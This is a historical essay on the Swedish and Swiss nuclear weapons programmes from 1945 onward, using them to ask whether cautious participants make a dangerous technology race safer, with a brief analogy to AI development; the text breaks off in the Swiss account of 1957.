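# The Swiss and Swedish nuclear weapons programmes and what they show about cautious participants in arms races

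## What a small neutral country needed to build a bomb, and why it might want one

Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the Second World War and both Cold War alliances. From 1945, both prepared to build nuclear weapons. For years their governments put off deciding whether to build them, while scientists and officers worked on what would be needed if they later decided to go ahead. Both countries eventually gave up the option without building a bomb.

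The two programmes bear on whether an actor that professes restraint makes a race for a dangerous technology safer, makes it worse or changes little by joining. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because some companies say they build powerful AI in order to make it safer. There is a case for each answer. A careful entrant gains expertise, which earns it a hearing when others negotiate limits, and if it later stops, it shows that stopping is possible. But it may also alarm its neighbours, train specialists and make the race seem more respectable. If the strongest competitors ignore it, its entry may make no difference. Sweden and Switzerland are useful cases because both programmes have ended and historians have worked through much of the archives.

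### The cautious participant

An actor counts as a cautious participant if it passes three tests:

- It professes restraint about building or using the technology.
- It does real work towards the capability, with money, staff and equipment that shorten the path.
- It leaves the decision open, so that it could still go either way.

An abstainer may praise restraint just as warmly but does no work towards the weapon. Ireland is an example. In *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, a collection of studies by several historians, Lottaz and Iwama describe it as a neutral country that lacked the resources for a bomb and in 1958 began the United Nations diplomacy against the spread of nuclear weapons. An open competitor has decided to build the weapon and does so as fast as it can, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

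The political scientist Vipin Narang makes a similar distinction. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he counts at least 29 states that made some effort to go nuclear, 19 that tried to develop bombs and 10 that succeeded. His "sprinters" went straight for a weapon, while his "hedgers" had the potential and held off. He puts Sweden and Switzerland among the "hard hedgers", which in his scheme lack both a formal promise of protection from a great power and agreement at home on building weapons. The Arms Control Association's review of his book, *Seeking the Bomb*, describes the position of such states as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

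Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government is really undecided about building a bomb. One that has secretly decided to build will also profess restraint, and its laboratories will look much the same. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, consider it very hard, perhaps impossible, to be certain of another state's intentions, which can also change. Historians can now check Sweden's and Switzerland's public statements against government and military papers, but nobody watching a programme still under way can do the same.

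### Arms race and proliferation

The word "race" covers both an arms race, in which rivals that already have weapons add more and better ones, and proliferation, in which states that had none acquire them. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, uses the specialists' terms "vertical" for the build-up and "horizontal" for the spread, and notes how differently the two turned out. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, yet only nine countries have the bomb today. A Swedish or Swiss arsenal would have been tiny beside the superpowers' stockpiles, so any effect it had would have been mainly on the spread.

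Five states tested a nuclear weapon in the first two decades:

- 1945: the United States
- 1949: the Soviet Union
- 1952: the United Kingdom
- 1960: France
- 1964: China

Observers in the early 1960s expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. Early in 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so by then. India exploded a device in 1974, South Africa built weapons in the 1980s, and the other four never did. Robichaud attributes the error to forecasters treating the barriers as technical when they were largely political. But the technical barriers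 were considerable for a country of a few million people.

### From uranium to a weapon

A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain the explosive chain reaction. Both are made from natural uranium, less than one per cent of which is uranium-235, an isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant can raise that share until the uranium is fit for a weapon. Alternatively, operators can run uranium in a reactor, which turns part of it into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. This separation, called reprocessing, requires its own heavily shielded plant because used fuel is intensely radioactive. With the methods of the 1950s, enrichment required very large plants and vast amounts of electricity, so the reactor route was more realistic for a small country.

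Fissile material alone is of little military use. According to Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a state also needs the people and facilities to design a warhead and build it around the material, an aircraft or missile to carry it, and armed forces able to guard, maintain and use it under orders. They add a strategy for holding the option back and managing the reactions of others. Analysts usually measure a country's distance from the bomb by its fissile material, since that is the main bottleneck and the easiest part for outsiders to observe. Levite and Dalton warn that this measure can mislead. A state may have nearly enough material but no workable warhead, or a good design but no fissile material.

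The reactor route could also help hide a weapons programme and save money, since a country could build reactors for electricity and take plutonium from the same programme. How well this worked depended on the type of reactor. Most reactors need a material that slows down the neutrons released by fission. Ordinary water does this but also absorbs many of the neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium.

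A country with its own uranium could fuel a heavy-water reactor without foreign permission. This mattered after 1946, when the McMahon Act stopped American uranium exports, as Benno Zogg recounts in his chapter on Switzerland in Lottaz and Iwama. Western countries got enriched uranium for light-water reactors mainly from the United States. As the historian Thomas Jonter explains in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), buyers had to agree not to use the American fuel for weapons, and weapons-grade material is in any case harder to get from the used fuel of a light-water reactor.

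A government that chose heavy-water reactors for its power stations could obtain plutonium without making promises to a fuel supplier, and Sweden chose them for that reason. This independence was limited, because heavy water was difficult to produce and a foreign seller could attach conditions to it. At the end of the 1950s the United States made enriched uranium cheaper, partly to discourage the spread of weapons, and light-water reactors became the better bargain for anyone who only wanted electricity. A joint civilian and military programme was easy to defend while one reactor suited both purposes. Once the cheapest civilian reactor was a poor source of weapons plutonium, keeping the military option required extra spending that someone had to justify.

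### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon within a known time, without having built one. Sagan, a political scientist, treats it as a question of how quickly a government could produce a weapon if it chose to.

Specialists disagree about what counts as nuclear latency. Whitlark and Mehta count a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, and find 32 such states over the whole nuclear age. Ten of them acquired nuclear weapons, another seventeen had a weapons programme at some point, and five only ever had civilian programmes. This definition is easy to apply, but a country could employ weapon designers for years and still not count because it had no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* reports on a 2014 workshop in Washington where some specialists wanted a precise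 definition and others preferred a broad one that included expertise and resources as well as plants.

Hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping open or shortening the path to a bomb without deciding whether to build one. Levite proposed the idea in an earlier article to explain the behaviour of many states that started towards nuclear weapons and then turned back. Hedging requires intention as well as capability, so Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capabilities that build up in a civilian or other military programme without any plan for a nuclear weapon.

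A threshold state has enough knowledge and equipment to build a bomb soon after deciding to, which for Levite and Dalton means within roughly three to six months. They place latent states furthest from a bomb, hedgers closer, and threshold states just short of it. In their account, a hedger can turn back with modest sacrifice and hardly any loss of face. Closer to a bomb, prestige, sunk investment and pressure from friends and enemies make every choice harder, including staying put. Sweden still had no reprocessing plant when it renounced the bomb in 1968, so on this measure it hedged without reaching the threshold, and could retreat more easily than a threshold state.

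### What the treaty of 1968 asks

For most of the period, no general treaty banned states from building nuclear weapons. That changed when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that had done so kept their weapons, and any other country could join only as a state without them.

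Such a state promises not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them (Article II). It also accepts safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material from peaceful use (Article III). It keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy (Article IV). All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline (Article VI). A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests (Article X).

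The treaty does not define "manufacture", and it permits both enrichment and reprocessing. Brookings (2016) points out that a country with either technology unavoidably has some latent ability to build a bomb. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this, and that governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to reconsider in an emergency. One participant in Pilat's workshop also thought the treaty would not have been widely accepted without that option. Signing the treaty therefore ended a hedging country's official position of "not never" but let it keep most of its reactors, laboratories and trained people.

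### Armed neutrality

A neutral state stays out of other states' wars. If it means to be neutral in every future war, it cannot join an alliance in peacetime either, so no ally has a duty to rescue it. It must also keep foreign armies from crossing or using its territory, and under Article 10 of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutral powers, resisting such violations by force is not a hostile act. Armed neutrality is the policy of being strong enough to keep those armies out without help.

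Swiss neutrality dated from 1815 and rested on law, which the government interpreted so strictly that Switzerland did not join the United Nations until 2002. Swedish neutrality was a foreign policy and was never written into the constitution. Sweden joined no alliances in peacetime so that it could stay neutral in war, but it entered the United Nations in 1946.

Both countries had come through the years from 1939 to 1945 unharmed, and the memory of that escape shaped their planning. The Swiss widely credited their army and their neutrality. Zogg's account gives part of the credit to luck, diplomacy and collaboration with both the Axis and the Allies. But the popular explanation was the one that mattered in politics, and it was a reason to stay neutral and give the army modern weapons. Sweden had not fought a war for well over a century. Its long-serving foreign minister, Östen Undén, had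 believed in collective security through the League of Nations until the League began to fall apart in 1936, and had since favoured neutrality.

After 1945 both armies planned for war with the Soviet Union. Pascal Lottaz, in his chapter of the volume, quotes a historian's remark that in Swedish military planning "there was never talk of more than one enemy". Sweden planned to hold out until Western help arrived, which suggests it was less self-reliant than its doctrine of neutrality implied. In Switzerland, the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the launch of Sputnik a year later increased the fear of an attack from the east. Moscow regarded Swiss defence as more or less part of NATO's.

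On these premises, a small country facing a nuclear-armed great power, with no ally's arsenal to protect it, would need a deterrent of its own. Many officers in the 1950s also expected tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military forces on or near the battlefield, to become ordinary equipment. The Swiss government cited this expectation when it declared in 1958 that it would explore nuclear arms. An assessment for the Swiss foreign ministry considered whether neutrality might oblige a state to acquire them, but reached no firm conclusion. Other Swiss believed that a neutral country with a humanitarian calling should have nothing to do with such weapons.

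Neutrality was an argument for the bomb, but not a decisive one. Lottaz and Iwama compare six European countries outside the alliances. Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia considered nuclear weapons for years, while Ireland, Finland and Austria looked to diplomacy. The editors conclude that standing outside an alliance had little influence on these choices. They give more weight to how the Second World War had ended for each country, its technical ability and its position between the blocs. Finland and Austria had been on the losing side and could not count on the superpowers' tolerance. Sweden and Switzerland had intact industry and laboratories, and no peace treaty restrained them.

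## Sweden's programme, 1945 to 1972

Sweden's bomb work began on 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, when the Supreme Commander's representative at FOA, the defence research institute founded four months earlier, asked for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. The same day, the Supreme Commander applied to the government for research money without mentioning nuclear weapons. Parliament granted about 1.6 million kronor. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), a study of FOA's archive for the Swedish nuclear regulator, finds that the main purpose from the outset was to learn how to protect the country against the new weapon, but that FOA also wanted to know whether Sweden could make one.

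In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who headed FOA's chemistry department, suggested that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product. In the United States, civilian nuclear energy had instead been a by-product of the bomb project. Sweden's later plans were based on Ljunggren's idea. By the middle of 1946, 54 researchers were doing nuclear weapons research, half of them from outside FOA.

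In 1947 the government founded the company AB Atomenergi to carry out the civilian half of this plan, the development of nuclear energy. The state held four-sevenths of the shares and 24 industrial firms held the rest. In December 1949 FOA and the company agreed to share their results and do research for each other. Jonter's later report on the company describes how the two would divide the work if Sweden built a bomb. AB Atomenergi would extract uranium, make fuel, design the reactors, build a reprocessing plant and find heavy water that was not subject to foreign inspection. FOA would turn the plutonium into metal, design the weapon and study its effects.

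The company already meant to do most of its share of the work, because it wanted to produce heat and electricity. The main extra requirement was weapons-grade plutonium, which is almost pure plutonium-239. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, which can make a bomb go off too early. FOA wanted no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240, so the operators would have to change the fuel often, which makes electricity expensive.

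### What FOA thought a bomb would take

FOA made five main studies of the technical conditions for a Swedish bomb, in 1948, 1953, 1955, 1957 and 1965. A working group under the Supreme Commander made another in 1962. The costs below are from Jonter and cover different things, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Study | Planned output | Estimated cost or staff | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
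| 1948 | 5–10 bombs a year | 450 million kronor | At least eight years |
| 1953 | 1–3 or 3–5 bombs a year | 240 or 378 million kronor, plus running costs | First reactor in 1960, second in 1963 |
| 1955 | 3 or 5 bombs a year | 250 or 350 million kronor, plus running costs | Eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer |
| 1957 | 40 or 80 kg of plutonium a year | Up to 387 staff | First 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 |
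| 1962 | 100 bombs in all | 1,115–1,988 million kronor, depending on reactor and delivery system | First bomb in 1972 |
| 1965 | 100 bombs in all | 1,950 million kronor, with delivery systems and testing | Five and a half years from a decision |

Early estimates of how much plutonium a bomb needed rested on guesswork, because the Americans kept the essential numbers secret. The 1948 study proposed a reactor that would make about a kilogram of plutonium a day for five to ten bombs a year, which implies at least 36 kilograms in each. In 1950 Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, still thought 15 to 30 kilograms likely. By 1955 FOA had lowered its estimate to six, helped by data released that summer at a Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. At six kilograms each, the reactor proposed in 1948 would have made enough plutonium for about sixty bombs a year.

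Magnusson's 1955 study supported the choice of plutonium over enriched uranium. For an output of three bombs a year, a gaseous diffusion plant would cost slightly more to build than a plutonium plant and twice as much to run, while an electromagnetic plant would cost almost five times as much to build. Plutonium also suited a country that had not decided whether to build the bomb, since most of the plant and experience would serve the civilian programme if Sweden decided against the bomb. Magnusson now had in mind a weapon of only about 100 kilograms, light enough for a missile or a torpedo.

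The planners settled on about 100 tactical weapons, mainly for attack aircraft. According to Jonter, the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, wanted nuclear weapons primarily to use against an invasion, though he thought they could also deter one. The 1962 group estimated that the programme would cost 5 per cent of the defence budget if spread over ten years, or 2.7 per cent over about fifteen. It concluded that the armed forces could afford this without significant cuts to other weapons.

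FOA learned more with each study, but the expected dates for producing plutonium and a first bomb kept moving back. In 1957 it hoped to have the first ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 1963, and a year later that date had moved to 1965. By 1962 the expected date of the first bomb had moved from 1966 to 1972. The working group blamed delays in the civilian reactor programme, on which the military plan depended.

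In January 1958, AB Atomenergi had advised that a reactor built only for weapons plutonium would be cheaper and technically simpler than one that also produced energy. But nobody could present such a reactor as part of the civilian programme, so building one would have meant deciding in favour of the bomb. The shared programme let the government postpone that decision, but it also tied the bomb to a civilian timetable.

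### The argument becomes public

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb. The head of the air force had called for one in 1952, but the serious debate began in 1954, when Swedlund recommended nuclear weapons in a published defence report. The parties then had to take positions. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned that way, and the Centre Party was undecided. The governing Social Democrats were divided.

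Their leader, Tage Erlander, was prime minister from 1946 to 1969 and at first favoured acquiring the bomb. He had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on the subject, and took advice from an old college friend, the physicist Torsten Gustafson. His government did not hold its first meeting on the question until November 1955, ten years after FOA had started work.

When the Social Democratic party board discussed the question of a Swedish bomb in February 1956, Erlander proposed waiting, because Sweden did not yet know enough about the technical requirements to need a decision, and because a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union by encouraging other countries to build their own. Waiting benefited both sides, since opponents could campaign and work for disarmament while supporters continued technical preparations.

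Inga Thorsson, who led the federation of Social Democratic women, told the board that her organisation would publicly oppose the bomb. She and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out in protest. The board nevertheless agreed to put off the decision until 1958.

From then on Swedes argued openly about whether their country should have nuclear weapons. Newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. The reactors were public knowledge too. The king attended the 1954 inauguration of the first, a small research reactor in Stockholm. There were even postcards of it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009).

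The government kept FOA's technical studies secret, along with the cost estimates and the detailed plans for getting weapons plutonium from power reactors. Members of the parliamentary defence committee could ask to see such papers, but most members of parliament knew little about them. The public could therefore debate whether Sweden should have nuclear weapons without knowing how far the preparations had gone. Even in 1970, a 215-page government account of Swedish nuclear policy devoted 16 lines to the link with weapons.

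### Two programmes in July 1958

By 1958 FOA thought it knew enough for parliament to decide, and it drew up a research programme for each answer. The "device programme" would design a bomb if parliament said yes, and the "protection programme" would cover defence against other countries' nuclear weapons if it said no.

| | Device programme | Protection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
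| Cost | About 120 million kronor, 1959–65 | About 100 million kronor |
| Plutonium | Weapons grade, 10 kg by 1965 | Any grade |
| Intended result | A prototype bomb in 1966 | Knowledge of an attacker's weapons and how to withstand them |

The protection programme had almost three-quarters of the staff and five-sixths of the budget. Its work overlapped with weapons development because defending against nuclear weapons requires understanding how they work and what they do. FOA's researchers would still handle plutonium and study weapon designs, but officially they would be studying an enemy's weapons.

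The protection programme and the weapons-design programme both covered only research, and neither budget included the reactor or the reprocessing plant that a bomb would need. By choosing protection, parliament let FOA, the defence research institute, keep learning about bombs and postponed the expensive industrial decisions.

Parliament postponed the decision on nuclear weapons in July 1958, on Erlander's recommendation. The government argued that Sweden was not ready to decide and would lose little time by waiting. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed. The Conservatives said they supported tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a final decision. The bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons, and parliament would have to vote again before such work could start.

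In December 1958 Erlander announced a Social Democratic committee on nuclear weapons, which he chaired and which included members from both camps. A year later it reported that Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide. It also admitted that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and design research, and recommended a broader definition of protection. Under this policy, called freedom of action, Sweden postponed the decision while its research kept open the option of building weapons later.

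FOA tested the limit almost immediately by asking for an extra 5.6 million kronor in the 1960/61 budget to prepare the technical basis for a bomb. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused, and the government's instructions to FOA that year prohibited research meant to supply technical or economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. Two years later the government stopped issuing such instructions, and the ban lapsed without public explanation. Jonter suspects that ministers wanted the research to go further but did not dare ask parliament, where resistance had grown.

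### Did FOA break parliament's limits?

In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson began a long series on the programme in the magazine Ny Teknik. He argued that a small group of ministers, officers and researchers had misled the public, parliament and even part of the government. According to him, FOA kept designing a bomb, making components and working on plutonium production after parliament had forbidden such work, and military aims governed the civilian reactor programme.

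The government responded by appointing Olof Forssberg, the head of the defence ministry's legal secretariat, to investigate. He had full access to FOA's archive, and in 1987 he rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He read Parliament's 1958 decision narrowly, as a ban on research directed at designing a bomb but not on research into the effects of nuclear weapons, even if that research might also help a designer. He concluded that FOA had always kept within its instructions. He also confirmed that keeping a Swedish bomb possible had been an important secondary motive for the research until 1968.

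Jonter re-examined the files after FOA had declassified many of them, and he sides with Forssberg on most of the larger charges. He finds that Parliament had never banned every preparation for a bomb, and that its defence committee had a right to see the secret papers. He does not find that the military ran the civilian programme. FOA and AB Atomenergi shared people because Sweden had so few nuclear specialists, but they were often rivals. When FOA proposed closer work on plutonium in 1955, AB Atomenergi showed little interest. Until then, neither knew how far the other had come in separating plutonium.

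The registers of nuclear material are also evidence against a hidden stockpile. They show that FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium over the whole programme, roughly a tenth of what it thought one bomb needed. Larsson believed that this plutonium was weapons grade, but Forssberg found that it was not, by the criteria FOA used at the time.

Jonter thinks FOA overstepped the limits a few times between 1958 and 1962. His main example is a set of studies on producing weapons-grade plutonium, which FOA ordered from AB Atomenergi in September 1959. The resulting reports in 1960 gave technical details, staff numbers and costs. The government's instructions of that year prohibited research for this purpose.

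The reports could be defended on the grounds that they served the Supreme Commander, whom the instructions did not bind, or that FOA was free to supply information as long as it did no research for that purpose. Jonter replies that either defence would leave the limit with no practical meaning, and he is surely right. An engineer planning shelters needs to know the effects of a bomb, but not the cost of a plutonium factory.

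This was far from a conspiracy against the government, since Andersson was closely involved in defence planning and must have known about the studies. Ministers had also promised parliament a real choice later, so someone had to find out what a bomb would cost. The government had given FOA two instructions, and FOA could not follow both exactly. In his later article, Jonter describes protection research as, in practice, a cover for continued technical preparations.

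The matter is not fully settled. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped get the files declassified, disagreed with Jonter's analysis of the protection research. Several of AB Atomenergi's reports on weapons plutonium were still secret when Jonter wrote about them in 2002.

### How support fell away

The postponements gave the opponents time to organise. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons, or AMSA. The group sent prominent academics and cultural figures to speak in debates around the country. To avoid being discredited, it barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions. Thorsson organised meetings of her own, and trade unions, churches and temperance societies publicly opposed the bomb.

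Swedish public opinion turned against the bomb. In a 1957 poll, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted it and 36 per cent did not, with the rest unsure. By 1965, polls showed only 17 per cent in favour and 69 per cent against.

Erlander changed his mind too, though he did not say so publicly. His doubts began in 1957, according to his memoirs. In 1961 he told Undén, his foreign minister, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Meanwhile, he stayed out of the argument and tried to hold the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the Liberals together. Jonter finds it hard to imagine that Sweden would have abandoned its plans for nuclear weapons without Erlander's skilful management.

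Delay helped the opponents of a Swedish bomb, though Erlander may not have foreseen this. When he first proposed postponing the decision, supporters of the bomb may well have outnumbered opponents. Nine years later, a government that wanted nuclear weapons would have had to defy most of the country. But in 1956 Erlander still leaned towards the bomb and was trying to keep his party together. Postponement also left the outcome to events, and a serious crisis in the Baltic around 1960 might have turned opinion in favour of the bomb.

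Meanwhile, the armed forces were no longer united on nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the officers' case for the bomb had rested partly on American doctrine, which gave nuclear weapons a large part in the opening stage of a war. When the Kennedy administration moved away from that doctrine, Swedish planners began to reconsider. The army and navy also feared for their own budgets, because they expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear money. Air force officers had doubts too, because the bomb might take money from the new combat aircraft they were developing. The 1962 group had said that Sweden could pay for both, but evidently this had not convinced the services.

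In his 1965 report, the Supreme Commander called the bomb a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. Many officers had come to believe that the United States would protect Sweden in any case, which made the weapons easier to give up.

### The plutonium that never came

While the politicians waited, the industrial side of the plan was failing. AB Atomenergi had two heavy-water power reactors that might have supplied the plutonium. The first, at Ågesta south of Stockholm, started in 1963 and heated the suburb of Farsta. Jonter reports that, according to a 1961 company study, Ågesta could yield 19 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year if the operators changed the fuel often enough. The planners expected to make two bombs a year from that amount. But Ågesta had no equipment for changing fuel while running. Much of its heavy water was also American, and using it for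 weapons would have broken Sweden's agreement with the United States.

The second reactor, at Marviken on the Baltic coast, was to be much larger, and its designers did provide for refuelling during operation. In a memoir quoted by Arms Control Wonk, Peter Margen, who managed reactor projects at AB Atomenergi, recalled that his team wanted this for economic reasons. He wrote that its possible military value came up in discussion but never as an instruction.

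In 1962 the engineering firm ASEA calculated that Marviken could make up to 125 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, but that it could not supply much electricity while making the plutonium the military needed. This seriously weakened Ljunggren's idea of 1945, because a power station that produced little electricity while making plutonium offered little saving over a military reactor.

Marviken then developed problems as a power station. The designers changed the cooling system and tried to heat the steam further inside the reactor, which created safety problems and required enriched fuel. AB Atomenergi ordered the fuel from Britain and the heavy water from the United States, so using the reactor for a weapons programme would have broken the suppliers' conditions. The company abandoned the project in 1970 without ever starting the reactor.

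A reactor could not have supplied material for bombs without a reprocessing plant. In 1962 AB Atomenergi completed a preliminary design for a 116 million kronor plant at Sannäs, on the west coast, and it bought land there. But the civilian programme did not expect to need a reprocessing plant before 1975, and Sweden had a share in a European one under construction in Belgium.

The question of who should pay had already come up in October 1960. AB Atomenergi's director, Harry Brynielsson, doubted that his company should bear the whole cost, then estimated at 60 million kronor. Magnusson, speaking for FOA, replied that the armed forces were unlikely to pay it either. Brynielsson also said at the meeting that there was no civilian need for a Swedish heavy-water plant.

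By 1965 the electricity industry was turning to light-water reactors and cheap American fuel. If Sweden still wanted a bomb, it would have to build a separate military reactor, as AB Atomenergi had advised seven years earlier.

### Was Sweden six months from a bomb?

The best-known claim about the programme is that in 1965 Sweden could have had a bomb within six months. It comes from Larsson's series, and people still repeat it. If true, it would make Sweden a threshold state by Levite and Dalton's measure.

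The claim is partly right, because FOA knew bomb design well. Arms Control Wonk describes how scientists at FOA's research station at Grindsjön, south of Stockholm, chose an implosion design, in which explosives squeeze plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. They ran the calculations on one of the most powerful computers in northern Europe, compressed small samples of plutonium with explosives and built a prototype of the device that starts the reaction. In 1962 the military's planners thought a nuclear test desirable but not essential.

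But Sweden had no weapons-grade plutonium to put in the bomb, and no quick way to get any. Several things were missing:

- **A reprocessing plant.** AB Atomenergi estimated in 1960 that the planning would take nine months and the construction about two and a half years.
- **A secure supply of heavy water free of foreign inspection.** One military estimate was that Sweden had about half the 100 tonnes it needed.
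- **A finished delivery system.** The Lansen and Draken aircraft would both have needed further technical development to carry the bomb.

Former FOA researchers add that they still had to finish the design and build a laboratory for shaping the plutonium and assembling the weapon.

In 1965 the armed forces estimated that it would take five and a half years to get from a decision to production. The estimate assumed a programme of 100 weapons and a new reactor, and a rush to build one bomb might have been faster. In 1966 and 1967 officers sketched a plan to replace the American heavy water in the Ågesta reactor with Norwegian heavy water, but they never carried it out, and they would still have had to separate the plutonium.

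An estimate of a few years fits the evidence much better than one of six months. Jonter thought in 2001 that Sweden could probably have produced a first bomb within two years, which seems short for a country that had yet to build its reprocessing plant. Jonter's 2010 article, *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, gives the more cautious "within a few years", and Arms Control Wonk puts the earliest likely date in the early 1970s.

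The mistake may have arisen because people leave out a condition when they repeat FOA's 1955 conclusion. FOA had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb if it had the plutonium, but Sweden had no source of plutonium for the next ten years.

### Giving up the option

In 1965 the military chiefs tried to preserve Sweden's freedom of action through concrete preparations. They wanted about 50 million kronor for project planning, design work and stocks of raw materials, so that Sweden could build a weapon quickly if it decided to. FOA drew up a matching research plan and asked for 6 million kronor. The government granted 3 million, for other kinds of defence research, and parliament approved this in 1966. Jonter regards that vote as the practical end of the bomb plans, because without the preparations Sweden could no longer build a weapon in reasonable time or at reasonable cost.

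The formal end came two years later, when the defence bill of 1968 stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratified it on 9 January 1970. A description of Cole's study *Atomic Bombast* wrongly says Sweden signed in 1972, possibly because FOA finished closing down its plutonium work that year.

Closing the programme took several years because research into protection against nuclear weapons continued. From 1968 FOA moved staff and equipment from weapons work into materials research, and some of its experts later advised Sweden's disarmament negotiators. By 1972 it had shut down the plutonium experiments at its laboratory outside Stockholm and decontaminated the rooms. It kept small amounts of nuclear material for research until the mid-1980s. The last two grams of plutonium went to Uppsala University, and FOA poured its remaining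 seven kilograms of heavy water down the drain.

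## Switzerland's programme, 1945 to 1988

The Swiss army began considering nuclear weapons two days before the Swedish army did. On 15 August 1945 Hans Frick, a senior commander, asked the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, for an immediate study of whether Switzerland could use atomic weapons in its defence, as the historian Cerutti recounts in *Neutralité et sécurité*. The last official body concerned with the matter closed at the end of 1988. Much of what historians know about the years between comes from Stussi-Lauterburg's *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), a government history based partly on internal files of the general staff.

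### A research commission with a secret order

In November 1945 Kobelt founded the Study Commission for Atomic Energy and put the Zurich physicist Paul Scherrer in charge. Scherrer had good American connections. During the war Scherrer had invited the German physicist Werner Heisenberg to lecture in Zurich and introduced him to a man working for American intelligence who wanted to know how far the German bomb project had come.

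The commission's public purpose was to promote nuclear research, and in 1946 the government asked parliament to pay for it. Kobelt spoke openly about the military side but said that Switzerland did not plan to arm itself with nuclear weapons. On 5 February that year, he had signed confidential guidelines under which the commission was to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb or other suitable means of war", as quoted in the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*. Stussi-Lauterburg calls Kobelt's public statement a rather liberal interpretation of these instructions and adds that an honest answer would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad.

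The commission achieved little towards a bomb, mainly because it could not get uranium. Parliament had given it 18 million francs, but it spent just over half of that between 1947 and 1951, according to Benno Zogg's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama. Much of the money spent went on the search for uranium, in Switzerland and through middlemen abroad. The government approached China in 1947 and later South Africa. It did not sign a contract until 1954, when Belgium agreed, with British and American consent, to supply ten tonnes from the Congo, half of which went to the army.

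As in Sweden, the military relied on the civilian reactor programme. Paul Chaudet, the defence minister from 1955 to 1966, told his colleagues in 1956 that the great powers had gone from weapons to civilian energy, while in Switzerland any military use would depend on civilian progress. Reaktor AG, a consortium of private companies with heavy state support, bought the research reactor that the Americans had exhibited in Geneva in 1955. In 1960 it started up Diorit, the first Swiss-designed reactor, which used heavy water.

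The government's delegate for nuclear energy had wanted Switzerland to make its own heavy water, although the companies preferred cheaper imports. Zogg sees this as a sign that the government had weapons in mind. That is plausible, but a country without oil or coal also had other reasons to want energy independence. Tudda reports in *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* that the American embassy in Bern explained the Swiss preference for nuclear power this way in 1963.

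The United States also attached conditions to what it supplied to Switzerland. The two countries had signed an agreement on civilian nuclear energy in June 1956. In 1963, two Swiss companies wanted to buy tritium, a form of hydrogen used in luminous watch dials and to boost nuclear explosions. The US Atomic Energy Commission approved the sale only after a Swiss diplomat assured it that his government would accept American safeguards.

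### The declaration of July 1958

Interest in a Swiss bomb had probably weakened by 1955, but it revived when NATO included tactical nuclear weapons in its defence plans. Swiss officers' associations began to ask for such weapons. In December 1955 they gained an unlikely ally in the finance minister, Hans Streuli, who told a committee of ministers that the weapons would make the country's defence much stronger.

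On 29 March 1957 the chief of the general staff, Louis de Montmollin, convened a secret commission to advise the army on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. He forbade its members to speak about it to anyone he had not approved. Most were officers, but the group also included the government's delegate for nuclear energy; Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer; and the director of Reaktor AG, who was in charge of building Switzerland's civilian reactor.

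The commission finished its report that autumn and agreed unanimously that the army needed nuclear weapons. Without them, it argued, Switzerland would be a military vacuum in the middle of Europe, and an attacker from the east would strike at this weakest point. Bindschedler added that a neutral state had a right to nuclear weapons, and even a duty to acquire them if nothing else could protect its territory. The commission examined only the military and political sides of the question, and no Swiss study looked at the science until 1963.

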